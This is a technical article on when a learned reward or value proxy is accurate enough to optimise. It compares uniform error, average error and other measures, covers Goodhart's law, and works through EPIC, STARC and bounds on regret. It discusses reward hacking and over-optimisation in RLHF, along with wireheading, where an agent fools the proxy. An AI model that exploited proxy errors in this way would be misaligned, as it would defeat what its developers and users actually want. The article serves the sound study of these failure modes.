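# When an approximate reward or value function is accurate enough to optimise: uniform error bounds, average accuracy and regions without data

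## True functions, learned proxies and optimisers

Reinforcement learning methods train an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. For a board game, designers can write the reward function in one line, as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Nobody knows how to write one for a task such as giving helpful advice, so developers collect human judgements on a limited number of cases and fit a function to them. Training then maximises this fitted function, which is a proxy, or stand-in, for what people want.

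Real proxies match people's wishes only approximately, and there are several mathematical ways to define an approximate match. Two proxies that look equally accurate in testing may lead to very different outcomes once a system searches for the behaviour that scores highest. Below, f is the true function, which the designers want maximised, and g is the proxy.

### Reward, return, value and regret

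*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, introduces the basic vocabulary with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. For example, one policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

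To put numbers on this, suppose that the heater warms the room by one degree per step, that the room cools by one degree per step without it, and that the room starts at 65. The policy earns nothing at 65, 66 and 67, and then 1 at every step from 68 onwards. The return is the total reward over time. Because the thermostat runs indefinitely, a plain sum would be infinite, so reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the return is

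0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9³ / (1 − 0.9) = 7.29.

A value function gives the expected return from each state onward under a particular policy. A room at 67 has a reward of 0 but a value of 9, since it will be comfortable one step later and stay so. Because the value includes later rewards, errors in the reward add up. A reward that is 0.1 too high at every step makes the value 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 too high.

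The regret of a policy π is J* − J(π), where J(π) is the policy's expected return and J* is the highest expected return that any policy achieves. From a start at 65, no policy can bring the room to 68 sooner than the one above, so J* is 7.29. A thermostat that never switches the heater on has a return of 0 and a regret of 7.29. Regret is measured in true reward, even when the policy comes from optimising a proxy.

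### Fitting a proxy, then optimising it

Now suppose nobody has written down the comfort rule. An installer asks the occupants how comfortable they feel on several winter days, when the room is between 60 and 70 degrees, and fits a straight line to their answers. People liked the warmer days better, so the line slopes upwards, and over the sampled range it ranks the days more or less correctly. A thermostat that maximises this line never turns the heater off. Starting from 65, the room warms through the comfortable band between 68 and 72, which yields five rewards, and then keeps getting hotter. The true return is about 2.99 and the regret about 4.30, while the proxy score rises at every step.

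Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies the same procedure to language models. Developers start from a model that can already follow instructions. They show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model on the results. The usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers response A to response B with probability

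1 / (1 + e^−(g(A) − g(B))).

The comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores, and adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves those differences unchanged. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model until its responses score highly under g.

Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT largely adopted, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes new responses and the reward model g grades them without human involvement. The outcome of training therefore depends on the scores g assigns to responses other than the ones people judged.

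RLHF is also simpler than the thermostat's problem in one respect. In the standard setup, a prompt and its response make up a whole episode, and implementations usually set γ = 1. With only one step, the value of a response equals its reward, so f and g can stand for reward functions in some arguments and value functions in others. The two need separate treatment when actions have delayed effects.

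The function g can also be read as the agent's own value function, rather than as part of the training apparatus, as in RLHF. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who train a powerful agent, establish that its value function g meets some condition of similarity to the human value function f, and then deploy the agent to optimise the world. The distinction matters because a model trained against a reward model need not end up pursuing high reward-model scores as its own goal. The paper assumes an agent that does pursue g, and the mathematics of choosing by g is the same on both readings.

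### How optimisation changes which errors count

While nothing is optimising g, its errors matter in proportion to how often the situations behind them come up. Optimisation changes those proportions. Cross and colleagues define an optimiser as a map that takes a starting probability distribution p over states, a function g and a level of optimising power k, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution stays as it was. As k increases, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit all the probability gathers where g is at or near its highest level. Their main example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which gives state x the probability

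p(x) · e^(k·g(x)) / Σ_y p(y) · e^(k·g(y)).

This formula does not include the true function f, so whether optimising g also raises f depends entirely on how well the two agree where g is high.

Suppose there are 1,000 options, all initially equally likely. For 999 of them the proxy is right, with f = g = 0.5. The remaining option has a true value of f = 0, but the proxy gives it a perfect score of g = 1. Someone checking options at random would find the error once in 1,000 draws on average, and the mean error over all the options is 0.001.

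| Optimising power k | Probability of the misjudged option | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 12.9% | 0.565 | 0.435 |
| 20 | 95.7% | 0.978 | 0.022 |

The proxy is the same function in every row. At k = 20 the misjudged option is more than 950 times as likely as it was at the start, so an error that barely affected the average now determines the result. If the proxy had instead given 0 to an option worth 1, the optimiser would have avoided that option and obtained 0.5. The regret would be about 0.5 in both cases, but missing the good option would leave people roughly where they started instead of with almost nothing.

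The Boltzmann formula describes the optimum that most RLHF implementations aim for. They subtract a penalty from the reward according to how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from the one it started with. Lambert derives the optimal policy under such a penalty. To get the probability of each response, divide its reward by the penalty strength, take the exponential, multiply by the response's starting probability, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the Boltzmann optimiser with k equal to one over the penalty strength, so a weaker penalty means more optimising power. Actual training only approximates this optimum, to varying degrees.

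The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking in the same terms: optimisation shifts probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy while the true objective gets worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as a weighted mixture of true acceptability and a spurious component. It gives a two-point example in which RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable responses even though the reward looked predictive in training.

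Rare errors can get past testing even without an optimiser. The forum post *Risks from Approximate Value Learning* describes a hypothetical towel-folding robot that has a one in 100,000,000 chance, each second, of turning to something catastrophic. The robot has roughly a 73% chance of getting through a year of continuous tests without incident, and its expected time to failure is about three years. The probability of error is fixed in this example, but a search for high scores can increase it.

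### Goodhart's law

This general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that go under the name, two of which matter most for learned proxies.

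Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. In the simplest model, the proxy g is the goal f plus a random error, so a high g partly reflects a high f and partly a lucky error. Suppose an employer hires on a test score that is the sum of ability and luck, both normally distributed with mean zero and the same spread. A candidate who scores 4 has an expected ability of 2 and expected luck of 2. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild in their model, since a stricter cut-off still yields abler candidates on average, though less able than their scores suggest. But this depends on the normal distribution, and if luck has much heavier tails than ability, the very highest scores may reflect almost nothing but luck.

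Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for high g moves the system into states unlike those in which g and f were observed together, and the relation between them no longer holds. The thermostat with the straight-line proxy is an example. "Warmer is better" was a good enough summary between 60 and 70 degrees, but the data did not include the higher temperatures at which comfort stops rising. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, and distinguish it from a change of regime, in which a relation learned correctly in one region is replaced by a different one elsewhere.

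The two mechanisms call for different remedies. Repeated measurement averages out noise, so it helps the employer. Asking the occupants again on another ten winter days would not correct the thermostat's error, which lies at temperatures where nobody asked them. Extremal Goodhart can also reverse the relation, so that higher g means lower f, whereas regressional Goodhart in its simple form does not.

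The remaining two mechanisms are causal and adversarial Goodhart. Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody acts on the measure in a way that bypasses the goal, such as when a teacher raises students' grades by editing them. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other agents exploit the measure for their own ends, such as when people breed snakes to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, a more familiar failure in machine learning. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, the model does get better at earning proxy reward, but the proxy diverges from the goal. The usual safeguard against overfitting is to test on held-out examples, but if those come from the same distribution as the training data, they contain few of the points that an optimiser will later make common. Lambert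 calls over-optimisation fundamental and unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model. That may well be right, but it leaves open how large the loss is and under what conditions it stays small.

### Which kind of closeness is enough?

The installer's line followed the occupants' comfort reasonably well on the sampled days, and the proxy for the 1,000 options had a tiny average error. But neither was close to the true function at every point, and in both cases the optimiser ended up where the error was large. There are four competing views on which kind of closeness between f and g makes it safe to optimise g.

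One view is that closeness everywhere is enough, because if the proxy g never differs from the true function f by more than a small amount, even unlimited optimisation of g can lose only a little value as measured by f. A second view, held by Cross and colleagues, is that closeness checked on samples is not enough, because a proxy can pass a test that tolerates rare exceptions and still lead to disaster when optimised. A third view is that the optimiser should stop short of the highest score, for example by picking at random from the best-scoring fraction of options. The last view is that accuracy everywhere is the wrong thing to demand, since an agent can act well without a function that correctly scores every conceivable option, as long as it doesn't search all of them for the maximum.

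## What it can mean for a proxy to be close to the truth

Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and each option's true value is the number itself, so f(x) = x and the best option is x = 1. Consider two proxies for f.

Proxy A is x + 0.05·sin(100x), which adds a small wave to the true line and is never wrong by more than 0.05. Its highest point is near x = 0.96, where the wave adds almost 0.05 to an option that is already good. An optimiser that picks this point loses about 0.04 of true value compared with the best option.

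Proxy B equals x everywhere except between 0 and 0.0001, where it adds a triangular spike of height 2. B is therefore exactly right on 99.99% of the options. But it is highest at x = 0.00005, where it is about 2 and the true value is almost zero, so an optimiser that picks this point loses almost all of the available value.

A is clearly the safer function to maximise, yet most of the usual measures of closeness favour B.

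### Uniform error and average error

The uniform error is the largest gap between f and g at any point. A uniform error bound is a guarantee that

sup_x |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε,

where "sup" means the maximum, or the limit that the gap approaches if it never quite reaches one. Such a bound always refers to some set of options, and it promises nothing about options outside that set. Proxy A has a uniform error of 0.05 and proxy B has one of 2.

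The average error also depends on a sampling distribution D, from which the test points come:

δ = E_{x∼D} |f(x) − g(x)|.

If D is uniform over the interval, A's average error is about 0.032 and B's is 0.0001, the area of the triangle. By average error, B looks about 300 times better.

Many training methods minimise the mean squared error, E_{x∼D} (f(x) − g(x))², instead. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the spike counts for more. The square root of this quantity is 0.035 for A and 0.012 for B, which shrinks B's advantage to a factor of three. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, define the general family

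(E_{x∼D} |f(x) − g(x)|^p)^{1/p},

which gives the average error at p = 1 and the root mean square at p = 2, and approaches the largest error as p grows. At p = 3 the order finally reverses, with 0.038 for A and 0.058 for B. But no fixed p is safe against every spike. If B's spike were a tenth as wide, its distance at p = 3 would fall to 0.027 and B would look better again, although maximising it would be just as ruinous.

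### Tolerances and exceptions

Some tests count failures instead of averaging errors. One of the conditions that Cross and colleagues study is

Pr_{x∼D}[|f(x) − g(x)| > α] < β.

The tolerance α is the largest acceptable error, and the exception rate β is the share of sampled points allowed to exceed it. With α = β = 0.01, proxy B passes easily, but proxy A fails because its error is above 0.01 at about 87% of points.

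For worlds with finitely many states they use the exact disagreement rate, Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)] ≤ β, with D uniform. This measure allows no tolerance, so it counts every difference as an error, however small. Proxy A is wrong everywhere except at the 32 points where the wave crosses zero, so its disagreement rate is 100%, while B's is 0.01%. A tester who draws 1,000 options at random has about a 90% chance of missing B's spike.

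| Measure (D uniform) | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform error | 0.05 | 2 |
| Average error | 0.032 | 0.0001 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.035 | 0.012 |
| Share of points with error above 0.01 | 87% | 0.01% |
| Exact disagreement rate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Share of random pairs in the wrong order | 4% | 0.015% |
| Pearson distance | 0.061 | 0.020 |
| True value lost by maximising the proxy | 0.04 | 1.00 |

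Only the uniform error matches the bottom row on which proxy is safer. The measures in the two rows on pairs and Pearson distance are explained below.

### Which kinds of closeness imply which

A uniform bound implies the other bounds on error. If the gap is at most ε everywhere, then the average error is at most ε under every sampling distribution, and the error at every point is within a tolerance of ε. A uniform bound on the error in rewards also bounds the error in returns. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove in *STARC* that if two reward functions differ by at most ε on every transition, then the expected returns of any policy differ by at most ε/(1 − γ).

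The sample-based measures imply one another only in part:

- A small average error limits the exceptions. By Markov's inequality, the share of points with an error of at least α is at most δ/α. An average error of 0.0001 therefore allows at most 1% of points to have errors of 0.01 or more.
- Few exceptions imply a small average only if something caps the size of the exceptions. If no error exceeds M, the average error is at most α + βM. Without a cap, one rare point can make the average as large as one likes.
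- A small mean squared error implies a small average error, since the average is never larger than the root mean square.
- An exact disagreement rate of β implies an exception rate of at most β at every tolerance. The reverse fails, as proxy A shows.

None of these gives a uniform bound without further assumptions. One such assumption is that there are finitely many options and D gives each of them a probability of at least q. The largest error is then at most δ/q. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally likely options, q and the average error were both 0.001, so the largest possible error is 1, which is the error that proxy had at a single option. Another possible assumption is a limit on how steeply the error can rise. B's spike has a slope of 40,000, so a limit below that would rule out B.

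Average error also changes when the distribution does. The density ratio measures how many times likelier an outcome is under the optimised policy than under D. If this ratio never exceeds K, the average error under the optimised policy is at most K·δ. If an optimiser spreads its choices evenly over the interval that holds B's spike, K is 10,000. The average error is then at most 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, which is the true average height of the triangle. If the optimiser always picks the peak, no finite K exists, so the bound doesn't limit the error.

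### Why an error needs a scale

A value of ε is meaningful only relative to the units of f. Multiplying both f and proxy A by 100 changes no decision but raises the uniform error from 0.05 to 5.

Shrinking the units is more deceptive, because it can make a bad proxy look accurate. Suppose the thermostat earns 0.001 for each comfortable step instead of 1, and the proxy is the negative of this reward. The two never differ by more than 0.002, yet a thermostat that maximises the proxy avoids comfortable temperatures forever. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about squared-error distances in general. Multiplying a reward function by a large positive constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it orders policies. If a reward function and its negative are both multiplied by a small enough positive constant, they become arbitrarily close but still order all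 policies in opposite ways.

So an error bound has to be compared with the difference between the best and worst values of f. An ε of 0.05 is small if that difference is 1 and worthless if it is 0.05.

Cross and colleagues fix the scale in two ways. In their finite model, 0 stands for the worst imaginable outcome and 1 for the best, for humans and agent alike, whether or not any available state reaches those extremes. In their continuous model, every value function must reach both 0 and 1. They can require this because multiplying a value function by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the preferences over gambles it represents, so one can always choose the version that runs from 0 to 1.

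Rescaling in this way would expose proxy B. Its maximum is about 2, so rescaling would halve its scores and raise the average error to 0.25. But the tester would need to know the proxy's maximum, which means having already found the spike. Rescaling would also fail to expose a slightly different proxy, equal to 0.999x except for a spike between 0 and 0.0001 that reaches exactly 1. This proxy already runs from 0 to 1 and has an average error of about 0.00055, but its highest point is still at x = 0.00005.

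The human comparisons used to train reward models leave an additive constant undetermined for each prompt. It therefore makes sense to shift g on each prompt by the constant that brings it closest to f before measuring uniform error.

### Agreement on rankings

A proxy only has to rank the options correctly for us to choose well, so one might compare rankings instead of numerical values. The weakest condition of this kind is that f and g have the same best option, which guarantees zero regret as long as that option stays available. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable after deployment, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

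Requiring the proxy to rank all options in the same order as the true value removes this problem, but it does not guarantee the same choices under uncertainty. Suppose three outcomes have true values of 0, 0.6 and 1, and the proxy is the cube of the true value, giving 0, 0.216 and 1 in the same order. A coin flip between the best and worst outcomes has an expected value of 0.5 on both scales. This is worse than getting the middle outcome for certain according to the true value (0.6), but better according to the proxy (0.216). For the two to agree on all such gambles, the proxy must be a positive multiple of the true value plus a constant. A policy usually leads to several possible outcomes, so agreement on the order of policies is a stronger condition than agreement on the order of outcomes.

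Another measure, which allows for partial agreement, is the share of random pairs that both functions put in the same order. Developers estimate something like this when they test a reward model on human comparisons held back from training. Proxy A puts about 4% of pairs in the wrong order. The true values in each of these pairs are within 0.1 of each other, twice the uniform error, which is why a uniform bound gives an optimiser a guarantee. Proxy B misorders only about 0.015% of pairs, because an error requires one member of the pair to lie in the spike. Pairwise accuracy therefore has the same weakness as average error.

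### Distances that ignore rescaling and shaping

When rewards arrive over many steps, two reward functions can differ greatly and still rank all policies in the same order. In the thermostat example, the room warms or cools by one degree at every step, and γ = 0.9. Suppose we add 0.9 to the reward whenever the room arrives at 66 degrees and subtract 1 whenever it leaves. The room always leaves one step after arriving, so the penalty is discounted to 0.9 × 1 and cancels the bonus. From a start at 65 degrees, every policy has exactly the same return as before, although individual rewards have changed by as much as 1.

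This is an instance of potential shaping, which changes a reward function R into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and Φ any bounded function of the state. In the example, Φ is 1 at 66 degrees and 0 elsewhere. Along an infinite path all the added terms cancel except −Φ at the starting state, which no policy can affect.

#### EPIC

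Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that ignores both shaping and scale, and called it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It takes two steps. The first replaces each reward function with a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action. Raising Φ(s) lowers the first term and raises the others by the same amount, so the shaping drops out. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sampling distribution D of transitions. The EPIC distance is

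√((1 − ρ)/2),

the Pearson distance, which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

In a one-step choice such as the one between 0 and 1, the first step only subtracts the mean. This gives the table's values of 0.061 for proxy A and 0.020 for proxy B. EPIC solves the problem of scale, but with uniform sampling it still makes B look three times closer than A.

The regret theorem for EPIC makes the dependence on coverage explicit. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the regret from using the policy that is optimal for g instead of the one that is optimal for f is at most

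16 · K · ‖f‖₂ · D_EPIC(f, g) / (1 − γ),

where ‖f‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. K must be large enough that neither optimal policy, at any time, makes a transition more than K times as likely as D does. For uniform D, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. With 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, the number in front of ‖f‖₂ · D_EPIC could reach 16 × 4,096 × 20, or about 1.3 million. The theorem does show that regret goes to zero as the distance does. As a guarantee for any distance one is likely to measure, it may be far too loose to use.

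The paper also contains an experimental counterpart of proxy B. In a simulated maze, a point must travel around a wall to a goal. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it pays more than the goal does. They measured its EPIC distance from the true reward on transitions from several policies:

| Reward function | Distance, random policy's data | Distance, expert's data | Distance, mixed data | True return after training on it |
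|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2. On data from either the random policy or the expert alone, Mirage looked closer to the truth than a learned reward that worked nearly perfectly. Its error showed up on data from a mixture of the two, because the expert's actions took the point around the wall and the random actions took it off the direct path. However, the designers knew where the false peak was, and nobody testing a learned reward knows where its false peaks are.

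#### STARC

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound compares regret with the size of the rewards. When rewards are large but all policies earn nearly the same return, a regret that is tiny relative to the rewards may still be most of the difference in return between the best and worst policies. They also show that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies identically in every environment.

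Their alternative, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), is a family of distances that depend on the environment. A STARC distance first removes shaping from each reward function, along with any shift of reward between an action's possible next states that leaves the action's expected reward unchanged. It then divides each function by its size and measures the difference between the results. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions order all policies the same way.

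Write J_f(π) and J_g(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward and the proxy. For any two policies with J_g(π₂) ≥ J_g(π₁), STARC guarantees that

J_f(π₁) − J_f(π₂) ≤ U · (max J_f − min J_f) · d(f, g),

where d is the STARC distance and the maximum and minimum run over all policies. If optimising the proxy moves the system from π₁ to π₂, the true loss is therefore at most U·d, as a fraction of everything at stake. This covers partial optimisation as well as optimal policies. A matching theorem gives a lower bound, so that a large distance means some pair of policies exists for which following the proxy costs a lot. Gleave and colleagues had observed that no distance can give a lower bound across arbitrary environments, since in some environments actions make no difference and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this objection by taking the environment's dynamics into account.

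The constant U depends on the environment and on which STARC distance one chooses. Suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into a million options, and the proxy is correct except at the worst option, where it scores 2. Maximising the proxy then selects the worst option, yet the root-mean-square version of STARC gives a distance of only about 0.007. The theorem still holds, but only because U is above 140 in this environment, and U grows with the number of options. A version that uses the largest gap instead gives about 2 for this proxy, the highest value possible, and about 0.12 for proxy A. All STARC distances are provably equivalent, but only up to constant factors, and with many options those factors can be so large that a spike produces a large value of one distance and a small value of another.

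In tests on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, the root-mean-square version had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, against 0.778 for EPIC. The environments had only 32 states each, so these results provide little evidence about rare errors in large environments. Distances are harder to estimate in continuous environments. In a simulated reaching task, the sampled distance between a reward function and a shaped version of itself was about 0.9 instead of 0, compared with 1.7 for the reward's negative. The distances were in a sensible order, but they were too inaccurate to use in the regret bound.

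### Does a close proxy exist, and does training find it?

Results called universal approximation theorems show that some neural networks can satisfy a uniform error bound. The best-known version concerns networks with a single hidden layer of artificial neurons, whose response function can be almost any standard one. For every continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and every ε above zero, some such network stays within ε of f at every point of the region.

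The theorem proves only that the network exists. It does not provide a way to find the network's parameters from a limited set of examples, and it does not apply outside the region. A network could match the occupants' comfort to within 0.01 at every temperature between 60 and 70 degrees but produce any score at 90.

A trained network can be much less accurate at some points than it is on average, even inside the region its training data cover. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 uniformly distributed samples of a wavy function of one variable. The average error was 0.0028, but the largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as big.

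Such gaps can arise even when a small network can represent the function exactly. Berner and colleagues also prove that, for some such functions, no learning method can achieve high uniform accuracy without an enormous number of samples. The proof uses bumps narrow enough to fit between the sample points. If every sample is zero, the data are consistent both with a function that is zero everywhere and with one that has a bump between the samples. The same thing happened in their experiments when they used one network as the true function and trained another on 100 samples of it. The largest error was about 11 times the average, because the true function had spikes that no sample had hit.

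## The view that closeness everywhere is enough

Of the measures above, only the uniform error picked out the safer of proxies A and B. In a comment on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a forum post announcing a paper of the same name, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalisation and that approximation errors by themselves do little harm. His argument concerns uniform error. If a proxy is within ε of the true function everywhere, maximising it gives a true value within 2ε of the best achievable. So if optimising a proxy gives a result far below the best achievable, the proxy must have been very inaccurate somewhere.

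Wentworth's examples are the bounty on dead snakes and the Soviet nail factories. The British offered the bounty to reduce the number of snakes, and as long as people caught wild ones, each dead snake meant one fewer. Once people started farming snakes, the number of dead ones had nothing to do with that goal. The Soviet factories earned rewards for the number of nails they made, so they made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

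Suppose a tonne of steel makes either 200,000 usable nails of 5 grams each or 10 million useless ones of 0.1 grams. Judged by the number of nails, the second plan is 50 times better, but its true value is zero. Improving the count's accuracy on ordinary nails would not have helped, because it was already accurate for them.

### The 2ε bound

Let x* be the option with the highest true value and x̂ the option with the highest proxy score. Suppose that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every option x. Then:

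1. f(x̂) ≥ g(x̂) − ε, because the proxy overrates x̂ by at most ε.
2. g(x̂) ≥ g(x*), because no option has a higher proxy score than x̂.
3. g(x*) ≥ f(x*) − ε, because the proxy underrates x* by at most ε.

Together these give f(x̂) ≥ f(x*) − 2ε, so the regret is at most 2ε.

The constant 2 cannot be improved in general. Suppose ε is 0.05, one option is worth 0.80 and another 0.70, and the proxy scores both at 0.75. An optimiser may then choose the second option and lose 0.10, which is exactly 2ε. The actual loss is often smaller. Proxy A also had a uniform error of 0.05, and maximising it lost only 0.04.

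The proof does not depend on the number of options, their probabilities or the search method, so the bound is the same whether the optimiser compares ten options or every possible one. If the optimiser only gets within η of the highest proxy score, the regret is at most 2ε + η.

Similarly, under partial optimisation, a policy change that does not lower the expected proxy score can lower the expected true value by at most 2ε. For the Boltzmann optimiser, the expected proxy score never falls as k increases, so the expected true value may rise and then fall, but never to more than 2ε below any earlier level. A uniform bound therefore rules out catastrophic forms of Goodhart's law, though not mild ones, provided that ε is small compared with the range of f.

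The proof also shows where to look for the error after a failure. If maximising the proxy loses an amount L, the proxy must be wrong by at least L/2 at x* or x̂. In the nail factories, the error was at x̂, the plan to make tiny nails.

### Which errors can do harm

The proof uses the error at only two options, and in only one direction at each. Langlois develops this point for policies in *Bounding Goodhart's Law*. Let π* be the policy we compare against and π̂ the policy that comes from optimising the proxy. The difference between their true returns splits into three parts:

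J_f(π*) − J_f(π̂) = [J_f(π*) − J_g(π*)] + [J_g(π*) − J_g(π̂)] + [J_g(π̂) − J_f(π̂)].

The first bracket is large only if the proxy assigns π* too low a value. The second is large only if π̂ scores much lower than π* on the proxy, which successful optimisation prevents. The third is large only if the proxy assigns π̂ too high a value. Adding upper bounds on the three brackets gives an upper bound on the regret.

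Suppose the best plan is worth 0.80 and has a proxy score of 0.75, while the plan with the highest proxy score, 0.78, is worth 0.70. The three brackets are 0.05, −0.03 and 0.08, which add up to the loss of 0.10. Now add a plan worth 0.50 that the proxy scores at −10. The uniform error rises to 10.5 and the 2ε bound to 21, but the optimiser still chooses the same plan. Likewise, if proxy B's spike pointed downwards, maximising B would select x = 1 and lose nothing.

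Langlois concludes that, without better information, it is safer for a proxy to err on the low side. But the second and third conditions are in tension. Optimising π̂ for the proxy steers it towards states with high proxy scores, which are more likely to be overrated. Nobody knows in advance which states π̂ will visit, so in practice we would want the proxy not to overrate any state π̂ could reach. That is still half of a uniform bound, the limit on overestimates, which the snake farm and tiny nail examples violate.

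The comparison policy π* need not be optimal. If it is a human's policy, the same three conditions guarantee that π̂ does at most slightly worse than the human, and it may do much better. This makes the first condition easier to check, because we can collect examples of what humans do. Langlois sketches a learning procedure on this basis:

1. Collect human demonstrations with true reward labels, and fit a proxy that does not underestimate them.
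2. Train a policy to maximise the proxy.
3. Record what the new policy does, without labelling it, and add some more human demonstrations.
4. Lower the proxy's scores on all this new data as far as possible, while still not underestimating the labelled human examples.
5. Return to step 2.

If the policy earns a high score by doing something unlike the human demonstrations, step 4 removes that score. Behaviour that resembles the demonstrations keeps its score, because the proxy must not underestimate the demonstrations. Langlois calls the proposal very flawed and offers it only to show how one might use the bounds. The proposal relies on the proxy being flexible enough to lower the scores of unfamiliar behaviour without lowering those of behaviour like the demonstrations, and on people being able to evaluate the true reward of what humans do.

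Langlois also distinguishes errors about what to value from errors about how much to value it. Suppose only a small region of states has any true reward. A proxy that rewards that region by slightly the wrong amount satisfies the bound with a small ε. If the proxy rewards a different region instead, it is wrong by the full reward in both regions, and the policy that maximises the proxy may earn no true reward.

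In a reply, the alignment researcher Abram Demski calls a uniform bound "a very unrealistic sort of bound to have for many cases". He thinks it more realistic to assume a low average error under some distribution, such as the plans that humans might think of. He expects a few cases to have very high error, such as wireheading, where an agent fools the proxy entirely. A maximiser may well choose those cases. The one-sided conditions do not remove this problem, because the proxy overrates a wireheading plan and the optimised policy would carry it out. Demski doubts the theorem's premise but does not dispute the theorem itself. Whether data could ever secure that premise is a separate question.

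In another reply, a co-author of the paper on variants of Goodhart's law argues that Langlois's result applies only to regressional Goodhart, because it assumes a known, correct model of the system and no adversarial pressure. This seems too narrow a reading of the inequality. If the bound holds in every reachable state, it also holds in extreme states and in states where somebody has tampered with the measure. But the objection is a good reason to doubt that anyone could list all those states beforehand. For example, people who respond to a bounty by building snake farms create situations that the original model did not contain.

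### Errors that accumulate over time

A language model that answers a single prompt makes one choice, so the 2ε bound applies to it directly. For an agent that acts over many steps, the guarantee depends on whether ε measures the error in rewards or in values.

#### Errors in the reward

Suppose first that the proxy reward is within ε of the true reward at every step. After discounting, the errors are at most ε, γε, γ²ε and so on, which add up to ε/(1 − γ), so the expected return of any policy changes by no more than that. If we treat whole policies as the options, the 2ε argument gives a regret of at most

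2ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the approximate reward is within 0.01 (1% of the range) of the true reward everywhere, optimising it lowers the true return by at most 2 (2% of the maximum).

One commenter on the forum post, who had proved related results during a PhD, calls this bound "horrible". That seems too harsh when rewards arrive at every step, since the factor 1/(1 − γ) multiplies the achievable return as well as the loss, but it is fair when rewards are rare. Suppose an agent's only reward is 1 for finishing a task, which takes 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, the return from finishing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the proxy mistakenly gives 0.01 per step for loitering, loitering forever has a proxy return of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, so the agent never finishes the task. It loses all the available true value, although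 the reward error never exceeds 0.01. The theorem still holds, because 0.37 is less than the bound of 2, but the bound is uninformative because no policy could lose more than 0.37.

#### Errors in the value function

Now suppose the agent knows the immediate rewards but uses an approximate value function to judge what comes later. Let f(s) be the highest expected return achievable from state s, and let g(s) be an estimate within ε of it for every s. The agent acts greedily, which means that in each state s it picks the action with the highest

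r(s, a) + γ·E[g(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward and s′ the next state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that this policy loses at most

2γε/(1 − γ)

from any starting state. Their result is slightly tighter than an earlier one by Dimitri Bertsekas.

The proof starts from the state z with the largest loss, L. Let a be the best action in z and b the action the agent picks. E_a and E_b are averages over the next state after a and b, respectively.

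1. r(z, a) + γE_a[g] ≤ r(z, b) + γE_b[g], because the agent picked b.
2. r(z, a) + γE_a[f] ≤ r(z, b) + γE_b[f] + 2γε, because replacing g with f changes each side by at most γε.
3. The choice of b therefore costs at most 2γε if the agent acts perfectly afterwards. It may not act perfectly, but from the next state onwards it loses at most L, which the discount reduces to γL.
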